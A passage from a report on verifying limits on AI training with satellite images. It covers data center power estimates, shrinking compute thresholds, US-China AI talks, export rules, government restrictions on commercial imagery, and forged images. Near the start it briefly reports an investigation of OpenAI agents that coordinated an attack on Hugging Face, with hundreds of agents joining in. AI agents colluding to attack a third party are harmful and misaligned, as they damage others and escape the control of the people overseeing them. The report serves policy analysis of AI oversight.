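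Outsiders with access to records could learn much more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Images of a data center could not have provided those numbers. An independent investigator with similar access to training logs could also have checked the pauses, if the logs were complete.

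A complete shutdown would be easier to verify from outside. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks governments that wanted to pause training now would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed closed. He says he is not an expert and wrote the article partly with AI, but the reasoning is sound. If all of a site's cooling units stay cold for weeks, its chips can't be doing much. But a shutdown would cut off everyone using the site for permitted work, so governments would have to accept a much broader restriction because they couldn't verify a narrower one.

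### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Many proposals set a threshold, such as a maximum number of operations for a training run or a minimum size for sites that owners must declare. Better algorithms gradually undermine both kinds of threshold, because developers need less computing to reach the same ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who needed 10,000 H100s to train a model in 2022 could have used about 1,100 to train an equally capable one in the same amount of time in 2024.

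Chips also improve. Scher and Thiergart cite growth of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt. Together, the two trends would divide the power needed for a given ability by 3 × 1.6, or 4.8, each year. A training run that needed a 100 MW site would need about 21 MW a year later and 4.3 MW after two years, which is below the 10 MW at which Clymer's classifier stopped recognizing data centers.

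A limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years to keep blocking models of the same ability. At the lower limit, inspectors would have to check many more sites, most of them doing ordinary work. If the limit stayed at 10^26, the agreement would permit increasingly capable models.

The factor of three is an average from past language models, and future progress could be faster or slower. Large sites would remain relevant because their owners can use the better algorithms too. An agreement that covered only the most capable models of the day could still concentrate on the largest data centers. An agreement meant to prevent anyone from obtaining AI with a particular dangerous ability would have to cover smaller and smaller data centers, and satellites would become less useful each year.

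Computing used after training also matters, because recent models often become more capable when they use more of it to work through each question. A limit on training would not cover this use, and a satellite would not detect it.

### Official steps in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI, but they have not agreed on any limit that satellites could help verify. In September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments describe its purpose as an exchange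 of views on risks and benefits.

On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

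The most specific agreement reported between Trump and Xi would be especially hard to check from outside. Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Harack and colleagues consider detailed rules for AI weapons among the hardest to verify, partly because the necessary access would expose military secrets.

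The incident channel could create some demand for outside monitoring. If one government reported an accident at a data center and said it had shut the site down, the other could look for cold cooling units. Panda proposes a separate exchange between verification experts and recommends that the technical work begin even if an agreement seems unlikely. Experts from both countries could, for example, estimate the power use of a few volunteer sites from images and compare their estimates with the meter readings. Slower development has public support, at least in the United States, where 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast in an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). Some of them may not want foreign inspectors in American data centers, however.

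Domestic measures rely more on access to companies. Six American companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors with enough access could check safeguards and pauses that satellites can't detect, but the announcement doesn't specify how much access they will get.

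New American export rules create the most immediate need for monitoring. Remote access had been a lawful way for Chinese companies to use chips they couldn't buy, but on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted it for certain advanced chips and servers. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, relaying a TechCrunch report on the planned rule, gives a threshold equivalent to about 750 H100s. Exporters and data center operators would have to check who owned and controlled their customers.

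Based on Epoch AI's figure for power per chip at Colossus 1, a group of 750 H100s needs only about 1 MW, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. Officials would therefore depend on customer records to enforce the rule at most sites, but images could help at the largest ones. At Nusajaya in Malaysia, for instance, officials could compare the number of chips on export licenses with the number that the site's 473 MW of IT power could support. If the licenses covered far more chips than that, some would have to be idle or somewhere else.

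## Who controls the images, and what publishing them can cost

To compare export licenses with a data center in Malaysia, an analyst needs a sharp image of the site, and only a few companies sell those. Governments license these companies and are often their largest customers. In 2025 and 2026, the US government used that position to cut off Ukraine's armed forces from images, and then to limit researchers' and journalists' access to images of the Middle East.

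### How an analyst gets an image

Analysts usually start with free archives such as Google Earth Pro, Europe's Sentinel images and NASA's Landsat collection. When these images are too old or too coarse, they can buy one from a vendor's archive or pay the vendor to take a new one, which the industry calls tasking.

Tasking a satellite to take a new image is the least certain option, because the order competes with others for the satellite's time and cloud may spoil the picture. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, Vantor's ten satellites can return to a high-priority spot 15 times a day and deliver an image within 15 minutes. A small research group's order is unlikely to get that priority. The Federation of American Scientists finds older images easier to obtain than new ones, which is one reason it considers satellite images better for tracking construction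 than for watching a site in operation.

The Federation's prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Because sellers can set a minimum area, photographing even one building can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. With a minimum of 25 square kilometers, an image costs $375 at the lowest price and $5,000 at $200 per square kilometer. At $375 each, monthly images of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $450,000 a year. A research institute could afford that, but a residents' group would probably have to limit itself to images from one or two dates.

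Buyers normally get a license to use an image, and the license terms determine whether they can publish it. Many of the sharp images that Epoch AI publishes come from Airbus, a European company, through an American reseller. Epoch's database began with American sites, but it depends partly on a foreign supplier.

### Orders, requests and vendors' own rules

The United States has allowed private companies to operate imaging satellites since 1992. They need a license from the Commerce Department, and the law permits restrictions on grounds of national security or foreign policy, as Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* points out. Under rules adopted in 2020, the department can order a company to temporarily stop collecting or selling images of an area. The rules largely exempt satellites whose images are no better than those available from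 foreign companies, because an order would achieve little if buyers could get the same images elsewhere.

Similar reasoning underlies a 1996 law that bars American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those routinely available from foreign sellers. The limit was 2 m until 2020, when the Commerce Department changed it to 40 cm.

A government can also keep images off the market without a formal order by buying exclusive rights to them. The United States did this in late 2001 with the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan.

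Vendors also set their own restrictions. Vantor, formerly Maxar, may limit who can order new images or buy archived ones of areas where American and allied forces are operating. The company says it decides independently when to do this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

### Ukraine, March 2025

On 6 March 2025, Ukrainian forces lost access to Maxar images supplied through the US government, shortly after the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. ABC News quoted the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that it had temporarily suspended Ukraine's use of the agency's main portal for commercial images bought by the US government (Seyler, 2025).

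Arab News reported that Maxar had disabled Ukraine's access to its imagery, but also quoted the company as saying that the US government had decided to suspend the accounts. On 8 March, Maxar (2025) said that Ukraine was not a direct customer and that service to direct customers had not changed. According to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*, users reported that access was returning on 12 March, a day after talks between the US and Ukrainian governments.

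Losing images for six days would matter little to an analyst dating a construction site. But a government or international body that monitored AI sites through the same portal could lose access just as suddenly. A direct contract with the vendor would avoid this problem, though the vendor could still impose its own limits.

### The Middle East in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Planet restricted its images of the region in stages:

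| Date in 2026 | Planet's terms |
|---|---|
| Early March | Four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 9–10 March | Two-week delay, now also covering all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4–5 April | Indefinite withholding of images taken since 9 March, with some released case by case |
| By early July | Images of nearly 800 sites in Iran available again, with limits remaining elsewhere |
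| By November | Access to images of the Middle East partly restored |

Planet said it decided on the March delay itself after consulting experts inside and outside government. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates the company's note to customers to 9 March, and Arana (2026) reported the change the next day in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. In April, Planet cited a request from the US government but said it would "voluntarily withhold" the images until the conflict ended, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

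It is unclear how many companies received that request. Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* reports that Planet said the government had asked all satellite image providers, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Vantor was already limiting access, so officials may have seen no need to ask.

Compliance is also less voluntary when the request comes from a company's largest customer. According to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, an imagery expert told the BBC that companies with military contracts sometimes comply for commercial reasons. Planet would not say how much territory its limits covered, so the BBC inferred it from what it could still see on the company's portal. A formal order could have had defined terms, although the government might have kept them secret.

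It is doubtful that the limits kept images from Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. His comment is reported in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. The BBC and the *New York Times* also found replacements by turning to suppliers outside the United States, BBC Arabic reported. A military with money and foreign contacts could presumably do the same, while a small aid group would find it harder.

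### What such limits would mean for AI sites

The restricted zone included the Gulf states, and therefore Khazna's data center at Ajman. A two-week delay would hardly affect monitoring of construction there, but a gap of nearly four months, like the one for Iran, could hide an entire stage of the work. Most of the steel frame, for example, went up between 10 June and 22 August 2025.

The Federation of American Scientists could still have checked Khazna's claims, because it used free Sentinel-2 images and Airbus images on Google Earth. But an analyst with only Sentinel-2 images would not have had the detail needed to identify cooling equipment. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes a tool that combines European Space Agency images with high-resolution American ones to monitor destruction in Gaza. The restrictions also made it harder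 for researchers there to identify what kind of building had been destroyed or which weapon had hit it.

Planet's satellites kept photographing Iran during the restrictions, so the company could later release about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. Withholding images this way delays analysis but does not prevent it. Limits on tasking can do more lasting damage, because an image nobody was allowed to order may never be taken. Without that image, an analyst could still date a new hall from later images, but could not check whether its chillers were warm during a promised shutdown.

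If an AI agreement bound the United States, the government would have a conflict of interest, because it could ask American vendors to withhold images of American data centers. It has already argued in court that xAI's data center is a matter of national security. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which Ballinger and Toombs think could increase official control over images. An agreement could instead guarantee access to commercial images of declared sites. A monitoring body would also be safer with direct contracts in several countries, since European and Chinese vendors answer to their own governments.

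### Forged images and wrong captions

Even an analyst with unrestricted access has to check that an image is genuine. AI can alter a real satellite image or generate a new one. In 2021, Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues used AI to turn a map of a Tacoma neighborhood into fake satellite images that resembled Seattle and Beijing.

Comparing satellite images from different sources can expose a false one, even if the investigator doesn't know how it was produced. After a missile brought down a Malaysia Airlines plane over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defense ministry published satellite images as evidence that Ukrainian missile launchers had left their base that day. The investigative group Bellingcat bought a commercial image of the base from the same day, found differences in the vegetation and vehicles, and concluded that the ministry had given its image a false date.

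An analyst who receives a suspicious image of a data center can ask for its catalog number and capture time, then look for the original in the vendor's archive. A second company's image from about the same date is a stronger check. Buying the original again through a reseller would show whether anyone had altered the copy, but would not provide a second observation of the site. Free images can expose a crude forgery, such as the addition of a large hall that doesn't exist.

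Shadows are another way to check an image. On level ground, a shadow's length equals the building's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A hall 20 m high casts a 20 m shadow when the sun is at 45°, and a shadow of about 35 m when it is at 30°. If the sun would have been at 45° at the stated date and time but the image shows a 35 m shadow, the date, the time, the height or the image is wrong.

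These checks work less well against physical decoys because every satellite photographs the same fake object. Russia and Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on runways. A company or state that wanted to exaggerate a data center's capacity could install empty chiller casings. The casings would stay cold in thermal images, but so would real chillers that were not running.

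A genuine image can also mislead if its description is wrong. When Planet restored its images of Iran, LB.ua (2026), citing the BBC, reported that they covered nearly 800 sites. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* reported that they revealed destruction across nearly 800 military sites. The BBC's analysis had concentrated on two areas, Isfahan and Bushehr, so it could not have established damage at all 800. The second article appears to have reported the number of sites photographed as the number damaged. A similar error in a data center listing could show a planned site as operating.

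### What the public gains from open maps

Public images let people check official accounts. On 2 March 2026, CNN published a picture of an operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Satellite images also helped the *New York Times* confirm that an American strike had hit an Iranian school. The photographs of xAI's turbines in Memphis did the same for a data center, on a smaller scale.

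Public maps can also help with energy planning. The Federation of American Scientists cites a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute that data centers will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% now. To narrow that range, planners need to know which announced projects are under construction. Utilities know about their own customers, but a national map could show when a developer has proposed the same project in several places.

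Both sides in an international dispute can buy the same commercial image and have their own experts examine it. This can help them agree on whether a building exists, though they may still disagree about what it is for.

Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, told Space.com in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that Planet's restrictions appeared to be the first to cover such a large region. She thought they would affect the American public's understanding of the war more than the battlefield. Her point about the battlefield is plausible given the foreign suppliers, but outsiders cannot know what images Iran would otherwise have bought or how it would have used them.

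### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The most serious objection to public maps is that they could help an attacker. In early March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. No one has established a link between these attacks and any published map. American officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran had used commercial images to select targets, but their stated concern was the safety of American forces.

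The lack of a known link is only weak reassurance, because an attacker has little reason to reveal how it chose a target. More importantly, data centers do not move. A two-week delay can protect troops who will be somewhere else by the time the image appears, but it does little for a building that is already visible in older images and whose address may be in a permit or press release.

A detailed map could still help an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists gives the coordinates of the Ajman site to a hundredth of an arcsecond, or about 30 cm on the ground, and labels the substations at Colossus. The coordinates add little to an image that anyone can find on Google Earth. Labels are more sensitive because they could direct an attacker with no expertise to the transformers, whose loss could shut down a site even if the data hall were undamaged. At Colossus, however, the local utility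 had already published the location of two substations.

Removing the labels would make it harder for other analysts to check whether a researcher has identified the equipment correctly, and mistaking one type of cooling unit for another can change a power estimate fourfold. For a site in a war zone, a reasonable compromise would be to publish its approximate location and capacity and share the labeled image only with reviewers. The case for withholding labels is much weaker for a site that is far from any conflict and whose permits already include blueprints.

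### Commercial secrecy and deterrence

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep sites secret. A landowner may raise the price after learning that the buyer is a large technology company, and a competitor may bid for the same power. These reasons are strongest before a company has secured the land and power. Once construction is under way, rivals can buy much of the information from firms such as SemiAnalysis, so a free map mainly helps people who can't afford a subscription.

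The effect on deterrence is harder to judge. Igor Morić, a researcher at Princeton University, calculates that commercial satellites could together photograph every place on Earth every few hours. He favors using satellites to count missiles under a treaty but warns that constant tracking could make nuclear war more likely. If the United States always knew where China's mobile launchers were, China might doubt they would survive a first strike and feel pressure to use them early.

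Unlike mobile launchers, data centers cannot move to avoid an attack, and a country does not need them to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Publishing their locations therefore does not create the danger Morić describes. It could still matter if the sites face a threat of sabotage, which gives governments a reason to hide them.

Monitoring construction doesn't require live images, so a short, publicly announced delay on images of conflict zones seems a better compromise than withholding them indefinitely. Checking that a data center has stayed shut during a pause would require faster access, but governments could give inspectors that access without releasing every image to the public immediately.
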